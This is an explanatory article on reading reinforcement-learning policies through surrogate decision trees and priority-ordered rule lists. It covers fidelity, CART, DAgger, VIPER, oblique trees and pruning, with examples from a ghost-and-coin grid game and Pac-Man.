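# Reading reinforcement-learning policies through decision rules fitted to observation-action pairs

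## What it means to read a policy through fitted rules

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives rewards and penalties, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to increase their total. Training produces a policy, which maps each observation to an action or to a probability for each action. In most current work, the policy is a neural network. To find out what such a policy does, researchers often log its observations and actions, fit a small set of rules that predicts the logged actions, and read the rules instead of the network.

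As an example, an agent and a ghost play a toy game on a 7-by-7 grid. Each turn, the agent moves up, right, down or left, and then the ghost moves one square at random. If the agent moves into a wall, it stays where it is. After some turns, a coin appears on a free square and stays there, and the ghost cannot enter that square. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the coin and -1 for meeting the ghost, and either event ends the game.

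An episode is one run from start to finish. Before each move, the policy receives an observation, here the positions of everything on the board, and outputs an action, which is its move. The return is the total reward of the episode, usually discounted so that a reward t moves away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose γ = 0.9, a coin is directly to the agent's right, the surrounding squares are open, and the ghost is in a far corner. For a policy that heads for the coin, Q(s, right) is 1. A step left puts the coin two squares away, so the reward arrives on the third move and Q(s, left) is 0.9², or 0.81. Some algorithms learn these values and pick the action with the largest one, while others adjust the action probabilities directly.

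A network for this game might have 147 inputs, one for each square and each of the three objects. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two layers of 64 units as a standard size. With four outputs, a network of that size would have 13,892 adjustable numbers, or parameters. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, works with a network of 12,038 parameters whose whole task is to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. Anyone can inspect a network's parameters and use them to calculate the move for a given position. But no single parameter stands for "the ghost is near", and calculating moves for a thousand positions doesn't produce a rule. A long run of wins doesn't show how the network chooses moves either, because many different ways of choosing them could lead to the same result.

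A surrogate is a simpler, readable model fitted to predict the actions of a policy network. It is fitted to pairs, each consisting of an observation and the action the policy took. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), for example, a trained network generates many such pairs, a fitting procedure turns them into a decision tree, and pruning then makes the tree smaller. Decision trees are the most common type of surrogate. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 34 works that build a surrogate of a policy, 17 of which use a decision tree.

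### One game, two ways of writing the rules

Suppose that the records of a trained policy in the ghost-and-coin game agree with three rules. Written as a tree and as a priority ordering, they look like this:

```
DECISION TREE                        PRIORITY ORDERING

Ghost within two squares?            1. Ghost within two squares: step away.
  yes -> step away                   2. Coin visible: step towards it.
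  no  -> Coin visible?               3. Otherwise: step right.
           yes -> step towards it
           no  -> step right
```

Distances are straight lines between the centres of squares. The coin is visible whenever it is on the board. Stepping away means making the move that leaves the ghost farthest away, and stepping towards means making the move that leaves the coin nearest. Ties go to the move that comes first in the order up, right, down, left.

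A reader starts at the top of the tree and follows the answers down to an action. In the priority ordering, also called a decision list, the reader checks the rules from the top and takes the action of the first one whose condition holds. The "otherwise" at the bottom guarantees that every position gets an action. The tree and the list here give the same move in all 112,896 arrangements of agent, ghost and coin, so they are the same function. A list is in effect a lopsided tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action.

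The order of rules 1 and 2 affects the agent's action only in conflict states, where both conditions hold and the rules name different actions. The list's apparent ranking of safety above money therefore describes behaviour only in those states. For example, if the agent is in the middle of the board, the ghost is two squares to its right and the coin is on the square between them, rule 1 gives left and rule 2 gives right, so the order decides. If the coin is on the agent's left instead, both conditions still hold, but both rules give left, and a record from this position fits either order. Only records from conflict states can show which of the two rules comes first, and a log may contain few of them.

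A clause's position in a list can also mislead. The first clause of a list that Garrido-Merchán extracted from the key-and-door network sends the agent to the goal if a path to it exists. No path exists until the door is open, so the clause doesn't apply at first and the agent goes for the key, even though the order of the list could be read as ranking the goal above the key.

### Three claims a reader may draw

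If the first rule in a fitted list is "if a ghost is within two squares, step away", a reader can take it as a prediction of the policy's next action, a summary of its behaviour, or a statement of what the network computes. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

Prediction is the easiest to check, by running the rules on held-back records and counting how often they give the policy's action. That share, called fidelity, is an average over the logged states and doesn't measure how well the rules would play. Garrido-Merchán fitted a nine-clause list to a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The list agreed with the network on about 90% of held-out states but scored only about 210, where the network typically scores about 490, because small errors accumulate over a long episode. Rules with low fidelity can also play well. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement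 Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a tree for the Atari game RoadRunner that matched its policy on only 54.7% of choices and slightly outplayed it.

To judge whether fitted rules summarise a policy, a reader needs to count them and check the terms they use. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted trees to 100,000 state-action pairs for each agent and, at a maximum depth of 15, got about 1,800 internal nodes per tree. A reader can follow any single decision through at most 15 tests, but can't hold the whole tree in mind. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) makes the general point that a tree with an intractable number of nodes may be no more interpretable than a network with an intractable number of neurons.

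The number of rules is a poor measure of simplicity when two lists use different vocabularies, because a single term can stand for a lot of computation. Garrido-Merchán's lists for the key-and-door task replace 12,038 parameters with a median of nine clauses, but those clauses use a navigation term that runs a shortest-path search over the grid, accounting for walls and the locked door. "Step away" in the ghost game involves a smaller computation of the same kind. Using such terms is not a flaw if the reader knows what they mean.

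The claim about what the network computes requires the most evidence, and records of behaviour cannot provide it. A lookup table with 112,896 entries could reproduce the three ghost-and-coin rules exactly without calculating any distances. A network might work in a similar way, compute the distance to the ghost, or do some of both, and the log would be the same in each case.

Telling them apart requires looking inside the network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They identified 59 channels of the network's internal memory that seemed to store future moves. Wiping the contents of those channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37. Overwriting the channels for box and agent movement changed the agent's action as intended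 in 88.1% of cases. Rules fitted to the agent's moves might have predicted many of the pushes, but they could not have shown that the network stored a plan several moves ahead. The analysis still left 21 channels unlabeled.

### Reading a policy and replacing it

Much of the work on decision trees in reinforcement learning is instead meant to produce a tree that acts in place of the network. Saulières lists 54 works in which the policy's form makes it readable, ten of which use decision trees, and classifies them separately from surrogates.

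Vos and Verwer's method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization, starts from a tree with a single leaf that gives every action equal probability. The algorithm runs the tree for 10,000 steps and estimates which actions turned out better or worse than expected. It shifts the action probabilities accordingly, fits a new tree to them, and keeps the new tree if it improves the training objective. After up to 1,500 rounds, it returns the best tree found, with each leaf set to its most probable action. On the pole-balancing task, trees limited to 16 leaves had an average return of 493.75, compared with 492.62 for a neural network trained with a related algorithm. The tree printed in the paper has four paths. For example, if the pole leans left and is turning left, the cart moves left.

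When a tree is itself the policy, its rules are the mechanism, because the policy computes each action by following a path through the tree. But the rules explain only that tree. The neural network with nearly the same return might push the cart the other way in many positions, so the tree is not evidence of how the network chooses actions.

The two aims can also require different trees. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, show this on a grid of four squares, where the agent is rewarded for acting in the goal square and all four actions there give the same reward. A tree with one split can play perfectly by going right from the left-hand column and down otherwise. A policy trained by Q-learning that breaks ties by action index usually goes left in the goal square. It then uses three different actions, so a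 tree with one split cannot copy it exactly, having only two leaves. Imitation found the ideal tree more often when the trained policy broke ties at random. The move left doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good player, but someone who wants to know what this policy does needs a tree that includes it, and the one-split tree that plays perfectly does not.

Garrido-Merchán's procedure moves from describing a policy to improving on it. The program extracts a list of rules from the network, then edits the rules and keeps any edit that raises the return. When the network had stopped training early, the edited list described a different and better policy, beating the network in all fifteen runs and agreeing with its choices only about 71% of the time.

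A tree can be trained directly on reward instead of by imitation, but this can be hard. Kohler and colleagues tested a formulation in which the learner picks each of the tree's questions before it acts. On the four-square grid, Q-learning found the best one-question tree in 3% of runs, though it solved the plain grid in about half. The researchers recommend imitation, or trees whose shape is fixed in advance. So even people who only want a readable policy often start by fitting a tree to a network's choices, using the same methods as those who want to explain the network.

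### Why the work uses small games

Rules are only as readable as the features they mention. Vos and Verwer chose environments with informative features and left out image-based ones, where each feature is a single pixel, because a rule about one pixel's brightness tells a reader little. Small games have features that people can name, such as the position of a ghost or key, or the angle of a pole. The choice of features can also greatly affect the size of a tree. In the key-and-door task, trees fitted with one standard method had a median of 17 leaves when they could use relations between the agent and the objects, and 359 when they could use only absolute coordinates.

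A small game also has few enough states that researchers can check many of them, sometimes all. For a two-room version of the key-and-door task, Garrido-Merchán enumerated the 16,944 reachable states and queried the network's preferred action in each, to count exactly how often the rules and the network disagreed. The ghost-and-coin game has about seven times as many states, and checking them all would still be feasible. In bigger environments, researchers have to work from a sample, which may miss rare situations.

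In a small game, an experimenter can also edit the state. Garrido-Merchán moved the key-and-door task from the 8 by 8 grid used for fitting to grids of 6 by 6 and 16 by 16. The coordinate trees' return fell to zero, while the list built on relations still performed about as well as the network. In the ghost-and-coin game, an experimenter could make a smaller edit by keeping the agent and the coin in place, putting the ghost three squares away and then two, and checking whether the policy's move changes at the distance given in the first rule.

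## Recording the policy's choices and fitting a decision tree

In *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues fit a decision tree directly to a log of the policy's own play. The method doesn't need access to the inside of the network, so it works with any training algorithm and even with policies written by hand. But the experimenter has to make several choices before fitting the tree, and each one limits what the tree can show.

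### What goes into the records

The policy's own play is the obvious source of states, but a good policy keeps returning to a few situations and avoids others. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) encountered both problems in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*. An agent that balances a pole well spends most of its time with the pole nearly upright, so redundant records of that situation far outnumber the ones that matter for a successful episode. Unfavourable states may not appear at all, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In the ghost-and-coin game, a policy that keeps its distance from the ghost would leave few records with the ghost on an adjacent square, where a wrong move does the most harm.

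The experimenter can fill the gaps by querying the policy in random states, in states that the surrogate reaches when it plays, or, if the game is small enough, in every state. Garrido-Merchán queried every state in the two-room key-and-door task and also used separate runs of the policy to estimate how often it visits each one, so that common states would count for more in the fit.

Each state then needs a label. If the policy outputs probabilities, the label can be either the most probable action or an action sampled from those probabilities. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.6 to moving right and 0.4 to moving up in some state. A tree that outputs a single action can match only about 60% of the sampled labels there, even if it outputs the most probable action. Labelling each state with the most probable action removes this noise but loses the action's probability, so 0.51 and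 0.99 produce the same label.

Garrido-Merchán fits the tree to the policy's top action, breaking ties in a fixed order. A policy that always takes its top action differs slightly from the trained policy, and its return can be higher or lower. Garrido-Merchán therefore computes the difference in return separately, and counts disagreements both over the states that the original policy visits and over those that its top-action version visits. When actions are numbers, such as the force on a joint, each leaf of the tree holds a number, and counting exact matches is unsuitable. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for fitting rules to such policies, measures fidelity by mean squared error.

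The set of action labels also has to be chosen. If the labels are up, right, down and left, the tree needs separate branches for coins in different directions. With the labels "towards the coin" and "away from the ghost", one leaf can cover coins in every direction. Garrido-Merchán's rules avoid similar repetition by allowing the action to contain a variable, such as a direction, whose value comes from the rule's condition.

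The choice of features matters even more, because the tree can't respond to anything its features leave out. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) fitted a tree to a network that plays the Atari game Pong from screen images. The tree received seven numbers extracted from those images. The features they list describe the ball and the player's own paddle, so the tree's questions are easy to read. But if the network chooses different moves for two screens that differ only in the opponent's paddle, the tree must be wrong about at least one of them, because both screens give it the same seven numbers. Adding features carries a different risk, since the tree may pick one that is only correlated with what the network uses.

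A policy may also depend on the past. For the pole-balancing task, Engelhardt and colleagues wrote a policy by hand that reverses its previous push whenever the pole is nearly upright and moving slowly. Position and speed alone don't determine this move, so the researchers added the previous action to the features, and a tree of depth 3 then achieved the maximum score of 200. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) included features of the last four images and the last six actions for the platform game Super Mario Bros. in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Such a window is enough only if the policy's memory is no longer than the window. A network with internal memory, like the Sokoban player that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, may be carrying out a plan it formed many moves ago.

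Finally, the experimenter has to hold back some records for testing, and these should be whole episodes. In the ghost-and-coin game, the agent and the ghost each move at most one square per turn, so neighbouring records are nearly identical. If the experimenter sets aside a random 20% of records, a test record from the middle of an episode has a 96% chance of having at least one adjacent step in the training set. A large tree can then score well by storing its training records, without having found a rule that holds in new episodes. Holding back episodes helps less if the episodes themselves are alike. Ross and colleagues had a person drive laps of a kart-racing track and found most of the laps so similar that adding more did not improve the learner.

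### How CART grows a tree

Most of this work fits trees with CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the records in one group and looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the actions. For a numerical feature, such as the distance to the ghost, it tries different cutoffs. It then splits the records by that question and repeats the search within each resulting group.

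To compare questions, CART needs a measure of how mixed a group is. The usual one is the Gini impurity:

```
G = 1 - (p1² + p2² + ... + pK²)
```

Here p1 to pK are the shares of records in the group with each of the K actions. G is the chance that two records drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different actions. It is 0 if all the actions are the same and 0.5 for an even mix of two actions.

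Suppose a policy in the ghost-and-coin game has produced 100 records, 60 labelled "towards the coin" and 40 "away from the ghost". (The example leaves out moves that do both.) One candidate question is whether the ghost is near, meaning within two squares:

```
All 100 records:      60 towards, 40 away    G = 0.480

Ghost near (45):       7 towards, 38 away    G = 0.263
Ghost not near (55):  53 towards,  2 away    G = 0.070

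Weighted average:  0.45 × 0.263 + 0.55 × 0.070 = 0.157
```

The question cuts the impurity from 0.48 to about 0.157. If no other question cuts it more, CART puts this one at the top. Each side then becomes a leaf that predicts its most common action, which is moving away if the ghost is near and towards the coin otherwise. This tree matches 38 + 53 = 91 of the 100 records. A tree with no questions would always predict "towards" and match 60.

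The tree has a depth of 1, so each action follows from a single split. Adding a second level can change how we interpret the policy. Suppose CART next splits the ghost-near side by whether the coin is on an adjacent square. The policy takes the coin in six of the seven records where it is adjacent, and heads for the coin in one of the other 38. Agreement rises to 96 of 100, and the tree no longer describes a policy that always gives a nearby ghost priority over the coin. It now describes one that will take an adjacent coin even when the ghost is near.

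An extra split doesn't always change the tree's predictions. Suppose CART splits the records on the other side by whether the ghost is in the agent's row. It is in five records, with three moves towards the coin and two away. In the remaining 50, every move is towards the coin. The split lowers the impurity on this side from 0.070 to 0.044, which CART treats as an improvement. But "towards" is the most common action in both new leaves, so the predictions stay the same.

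A deep enough tree can match every record, as long as no two records have the same features but different actions. Its last few questions may then fit chance patterns in these 100 records, and only testing on held-back episodes can reveal this. The number of leaves can also double with each level, up to 1,024 at depth 10, so researchers cap the depth or the number of leaves, or prune the tree afterwards by replacing branches with leaves. One pruning method replaces a branch wherever the impurity is already low. With a threshold of 0.1, the side without a nearby ghost would become a leaf, and the other side would keep its second question. Another method merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which would remove the useless question about rows.

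CART is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best split at each step and never revises earlier ones. Suppose a policy steps up when exactly one of two conditions holds and down otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either condition alone leaves an even mix of ups and downs on both sides, so CART measures no gain from either split, even though the two conditions together predict every move.

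The order of the questions also reflects how well each one sorts the records, so it may differ from the order in which the policy applies its rules. Engelhardt and colleagues' handwritten policies allow a check, because their rules are known. One such policy drives an underpowered car out of a valley by pushing in the direction the car is already moving. If the car is standing still, the direction of the push depends on whether the car's position is above or below -0.4887. CART recovered almost the same rules. It can't test whether the speed is exactly zero, so it used one cutoff on each side of zero, and it put the position cutoff at -0.4880.

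The handwritten pole-balancing policy checks the pole's angle first and its previous action last, and only if the pole is nearly upright and moving slowly. The fitted tree checks the previous action first. Engelhardt and colleagues regard the two as the same decision process, and both score 200, but the printed rules differ in one kind of state. If the pole leans well to the right while swinging quickly back to the left, and the last push was to the left, the handwritten policy pushes right and the tree pushes left.

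### When the tree plays for itself

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the standard term "behavioural cloning" for fitting a surrogate to a fixed log of observation-action pairs. Small errors can add up when the surrogate plays, because its mistakes take it to states that the log doesn't cover. Ross and colleagues describe an example from Super Mario Bros., where their expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learner sometimes jumped too late, ended up pressed against the obstacle, and often stayed stuck there. More records of the expert's play didn't help, because the expert was never in that position and so never showed how to get out of it. In the worst case, the expected total loss from such mistakes grows with the square of the episode's length.

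Engelhardt and colleagues had the same problem in 2022 on the pendulum task, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The network's average return was -154, and a CART tree of depth 3 got -1,241. At the time they suspected that the relation between the state and the force was too complex for a small tree. In 2023 they traced much of the failure to the recorded data. The network swings the pendulum up quickly and keeps it there, so its log contains few examples of what to do in other states.

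DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' solution. Applied to a policy network and a tree, it works as follows:

1. Let the network play, and record its observations and actions.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Let the tree play, and log the states it reaches.
4. Query the network for its action in each of those states, and add these pairs to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records so far, and return to step 3.
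6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

The tree's moves determine which states are recorded, and the network supplies the action label for each one. If an early tree in the ghost-and-coin game walks into a corner with the ghost beside it, the next tree is fitted to data that includes what the network would do there.

Ross and colleagues tested the procedure with linear models instead of trees. On the kart track, which floats in space, a learner trained only on the human driver's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps it was trained on. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 records per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., they also tried letting the expert make some of the moves while collecting records, halving the expert's share each round. Mario travelled 3,030 units per stage on average, compared with 2,980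 when the learner played alone from the second round on, in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The researchers suggest that the expert's moves freed Mario from places where he would otherwise have stayed stuck, adding the same record over and over.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitting roughly 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear models and small networks, to existing networks. Behavioural cloning gave lower returns than DAgger on both the classic control tasks and simulated robots. The simpler policies almost always matched the original networks on the classic tasks, but on average they earned lower returns on the robots and on Atari games.

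Researchers use DAgger to fit trees for explanation as well as for play. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to fit a tree that imitates an agent, then uses the tree to describe the agent's behaviour. DAgger has two drawbacks for this purpose. First, the experimenter must be able to query the network in any state, so an old log is not enough. Second, some of the records come from states that the network would never reach by itself. Its outputs there are real, but training may never have shaped them, and the tree has to use some of its splits to reproduce them.

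### VIPER weights the records by what a mistake would cost

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees small enough for a program to prove properties of them, such as that a player never loses, and found that DAgger's trees were much larger than necessary. Their algorithm, VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction), follows the same loop but uses the network's action values to decide which records to weight most heavily.

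V(s) is the expected return from state s if the network follows its own policy throughout, so a tree that chooses action a there gives up V(s) - Q(s,a). Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, added up over the states the tree visits in an episode, give exactly the expected difference in return between the network and the tree. But nobody knows before fitting which wrong action a tree will choose, so VIPER assumes the worst one:

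```
weight(s) = V(s) - lowest Q(s,a) over all actions a
```

In each round, VIPER samples the records with probability proportional to their weights and fits a tree to the sample using ordinary CART. After the last round, it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

Two positions from the ghost-and-coin game, again with γ = 0.9, show the effect. In one, the coin is directly to the agent's right and the ghost is far away. The best move is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0.81, so the weight is 0.19. In the other, the ghost is directly to the agent's left and the coin is three squares to the right. Heading for the coin is worth 0.81 and stepping into the ghost is worth -1, so the weight is 1.81. VIPER draws a record of the second position about 9.5 times as often as one of the first.

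Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to illustrate the reason for the weight. The largest reward lies just off the corridor near its left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. The network goes left and turns off at the correct square. A surrogate that always goes left matches the network everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. One that always goes right differs from the network at every square but the last, yet earns almost the full reward. Counting disagreements would therefore rank the first surrogate higher, even though it loses far more reward.

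Someone who wants a description of the network should prefer the surrogate that goes left, which has a single error. VIPER's weight favours the other surrogate, and using it can leave out behaviour that this reader would want to know about. If all actions in a state are equally good, the weight is zero and VIPER never samples the state, even if the network always makes the same move there. The weight can also be large where the policy's choice hardly matters. If one of four moves leads to disaster and the other three are equally good, the record gets a high weight whichever of the three the network picks.

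Kohler and colleagues could not apply the weighting to networks trained with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts action probabilities and doesn't produce action values. Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its value. This makes the weight large where the network gives some action a very low probability, which is only an indirect sign that the action would lead to much lower reward.

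Later work includes the harm from mistakes in the impurity itself. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) can weight states in several ways when CART-style fitting compares questions. One weight is based on how often simulated play reaches a state. Another, close to VIPER's, is based on the damage done by taking the worst action in that state and nowhere else. This second weight would be zero in states where every action has the same value, so the method adds a small positive weight to all states to keep them in the fit.

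In 2018, Bastani and colleagues reported these trees:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, from seven features | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Simplified Pong with one paddle | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Balancing a pole while moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. Nodes include questions and leaves, so the Pong tree has 385 leaves and the pole-balancing tree has a single question. Unweighted DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same perfect score in Pong. The difference was proportionally larger for a score of 20, which took 127 nodes with VIPER and 3,459 with DAgger.

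These scores measure how well a tree plays, not its fidelity to the network. In the simplified Pong game, the 31-node tree averaged a perfect score over 50 games, but a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The original network did not have this flaw. Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding one question at the top, and the program then proved that the repaired tree never loses. A reader who relied on the unrepaired tree to understand the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had the same flaw.

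VIPER became a standard baseline, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extended it to games with several agents. Later papers also found limits. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted tree plays poorly if no tree approximates the network well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) agrees that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but argues that they still don't perform as well as possible for their size. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes VIPER as limited to settings with few dimensions. The half-cheetah result suggests that size is a large part of the problem, since that tree earned about 96% of the network's score but needed 4,879 leaves.

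### Questions about weighted sums

An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a cutoff. If the policy's choice depends on a combination of features, such as the angle of a pole and how fast it is turning, the boundary between left and right is slanted, and the tree has to approximate it with a staircase. Garrido-Merchán proves that with d features and a resolution of B steps per feature, a slanted boundary can require a number of rules that grows at least as fast as B^(d-1). With four features, doubling the resolution multiplies the number of rules by about eight but only halves the disagreement with the network.

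An oblique tree avoids the staircase by asking about weighted sums of features. In 2022, Engelhardt and colleagues found a single question of this kind that balances the pole perfectly for the full 200 steps:

```
push left if  2.788x - 1.843v + 41.16θ + 1.870ω < -0.0080,
otherwise push right
```

Here x and v are the position and velocity of the cart, and θ and ω are the angle and angular velocity of the pole. Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans slightly to the right (θ = 0.02) but is swinging to the left (ω = -0.5). The sum is 0.823 - 0.935 = -0.112, so the cart moves left, in the direction the pole is about to fall.

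The rule is short but not easy to understand, because it adds up a distance, a velocity, an angle and an angular velocity, and the total has no physical meaning. The size of a coefficient also doesn't reliably show how important it is, since it depends on the units. Measuring x in centimetres instead of metres would divide its coefficient by 100. In 2023, Engelhardt and colleagues therefore varied the coefficients of a similar rule one at a time and measured the effect on the return. The angle mattered most, and removing the cart's velocity entirely made no visible difference. The angle also had the largest coefficient in that rule, but in many of the other nodes they tested, the most important feature did not have the largest coefficient.

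The researchers' most striking result is a tree for LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land using three engines. The tree has two levels and three questions, with 31 adjustable numbers compared with the network's 9,797. However, each question combines eight features, which makes the tree oblique. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found ordinary trees easier to understand than oblique ones, so a smaller oblique tree isn't necessarily more readable.

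### Three ways of collecting states

Engelhardt and colleagues' 2023 paper compares three sources of 30,000 records each. The first is the network's own play. The second queries the network at random points in a box somewhat larger than the region it normally visits. The third is an iterative method much like DAgger. It starts with 20,000 records of the network's play, then in each of ten rounds adds 1,000 states from the play of the best tree so far, labelled by the network. Because the quality of oblique trees varies a lot with the random starting point, the researchers fitted ten at a time and kept the one with the highest return.

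The table gives the smallest depth at which a tree solved each task, meaning its average return reached a set threshold. An entry of 10+ means no tree up to depth 10 solved the task.

| Task | Own play, ordinary | Own play, oblique | Random states, oblique | Iterative, ordinary | Iterative, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 10+ | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| CartPole-SwingUp | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 7 |
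| LunarLander | 10+ | 10+ | 2 | 10+ | 2 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 1 | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 10+ | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Only the iterative method with oblique trees solved all seven tasks. Oblique trees fitted to the network's own play did little better than ordinary ones, and the iterative method helped ordinary trees only on the pendulum.

Random states worked well on some tasks and badly on others. Some can't occur in the game because the features constrain each other. For example, a pendulum's sine and cosine must belong to the same angle. Others are possible, but the network never visits them. In the valley task, the network would accelerate to the right in a region of high speed and far-right position that it never reached in its own play. Trees fitted to random states used some of their few splits to copy this choice, and played worse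 as a result. The iterative method adds only states that some tree has reached, but it is slower because it must fit and test many more trees. A full run on CartPole took 2,040 seconds, compared with 187 for the network's own play.

Adding every state the surrogate reaches may not be necessary. Engelhardt and colleagues tried keeping only those where the tree and the network disagreed, and saw no noticeable difference in performance. *ORCAID* includes this selection in its method, keeping states where the rules' action is far from the network's.

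Return was the only test of success in this comparison. Engelhardt and colleagues treat it as a measure of fidelity in the regions that matter for the task, but several of their own results are evidence against that. Many of the trees scored higher than the networks they came from, so they must have chosen different actions somewhere. On the continuous version of the valley task, the oblique tree with one question did best, and the returns of deeper trees fell back towards the network's slightly lower return. The researchers' explanation is that small trees can't reproduce the network's needless complications.

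### Pruning a fitted tree

Another way to get a small tree is to fit a large one and prune it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a 2026 manuscript still under revision, Ringer and Tokic start from trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On most of their ten tasks, these trees had about the same return as the networks. They did much worse on two simulated robots, with returns of 5,023 against the network's 8,898 for the half-cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 for a two-legged walker. On one version of LunarLander, the tree did better, with 233 against 149.

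Ringer and Tokic compare three ways of pruning: limiting the depth, stopping at low impurity, and a new method based on how the tree plays. The new method counts how often play passes through each node and removes a batch of the least-visited ones. It then tests the smaller tree in play and accepts the cut if the return hasn't fallen too far since the last step and is still above an overall minimum. Otherwise, it halves the batch and tries again, so that it keeps only the nodes whose removal would lower the return too much. After each step, it also merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action.

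This method did best on most tasks. On pole balancing, its last step cut the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. The results on LunarLander with continuous actions were less orderly. With 1,024 leaves, the average return was 236.5, or about 90% of the network's. It fell to 219.0 at 654 leaves and 137.9 at 116, then rose to 206.4, or 78% of the network's, at 32 leaves. The standard deviations ranged from about 90 to 165, so many of the differences between neighbouring steps may be noise.

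Pruning by return has the same drawback for a reader as VIPER's weight. A tree that Engelhardt and colleagues fitted to a network in the valley task had one leaf for "no acceleration". Changing that leaf to "left" simplified the tree and barely affected the return, but it removed an action that the network sometimes chooses. Someone who wants to describe the network can instead prune by agreement on held-back episodes, though rare situations also count for little in that average. In the example with 100 records, the leaf for an adjacent coin covers only seven, so a method that starts with the least-visited nodes would try to remove it first. If the return didn't fall, the pruned tree would again describe a policy that always gives the ghost priority.

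## Fitting a priority ordering of rules

In some game-playing programs, the policy itself is a priority ordering of rules. In *Low-Complexity Modular Policies* (2006), Szita and Lőrincz built such a program for Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while four ghosts give chase. Eating one of the four power dots briefly makes the ghosts edible, and catching them earns far more than eating dots. Each rule in the program has a condition, such as a ghost being less than four steps away, and switches a behaviour on or off, such as fleeing from the nearest ghost. Each rule also has a priority from 1 (highest) to 3, which carries over to the behaviour it switches on. If two active behaviours point in different directions, Pac-Man follows the one with the higher priority.

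The researchers wrote one policy of this kind by hand and had an algorithm learn others. In the journal version, *Learning to Play Using Low-Complexity Rule-Based Policies* (2007), the algorithm chooses from 42 handwritten rules to fill 30 slots, each with a fixed priority. It starts with random choices, has 1,000 policies play three games each, and looks at which rules the best 5% have in which slots. It then makes those choices more likely in the next round. Over 50 rounds, an important rule can move from a low-priority slot to a high-priority one. The best policy learned this way averaged 9,480 points over 50 games. In plain words, its rules are:

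```
Priority 1   Ghost less than 3 steps away: start fleeing.
Priority 1   Safe junction within easy reach: stop fleeing.
Priority 2   No edible ghosts: start heading for a power dot.
Priority 2   Edible ghost: start chasing it.
Priority 2   Few ghosts around, power dot less than 5 steps away:
             start moving away from the power dot.
Priority 3   Always: start heading for the centre of the remaining dots.
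```

The policies from all ten training runs averaged 8,186 points, compared with 7,547 for the handwritten policy and 8,064 for five human players.

The order of these rules is real, because the program uses the priority numbers to choose each move. A reader can still misunderstand it, because a behaviour stays on until a rule switches it off or another behaviour of the same priority replaces it. Suppose a ghost is four steps away and no safe junction is within easy reach. If Pac-Man is already fleeing, he keeps fleeing, but if the ghost has only just come that close, he continues towards the power dot. Someone who logged the distances without the on-off states would find two different moves for the same observation.

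Lower-priority behaviours can also affect the choice of action. If fleeing leaves two directions equally good, the behaviour with the next-highest priority picks between them. When Szita and Lőrincz allowed only one active behaviour at a time, the average score fell from 8,186 to 5,631. In another experiment, the algorithm had to choose from randomly generated rules, and it often failed to learn the correct priorities. The priorities it did learn still determined how those policies acted, but the policies played worse.

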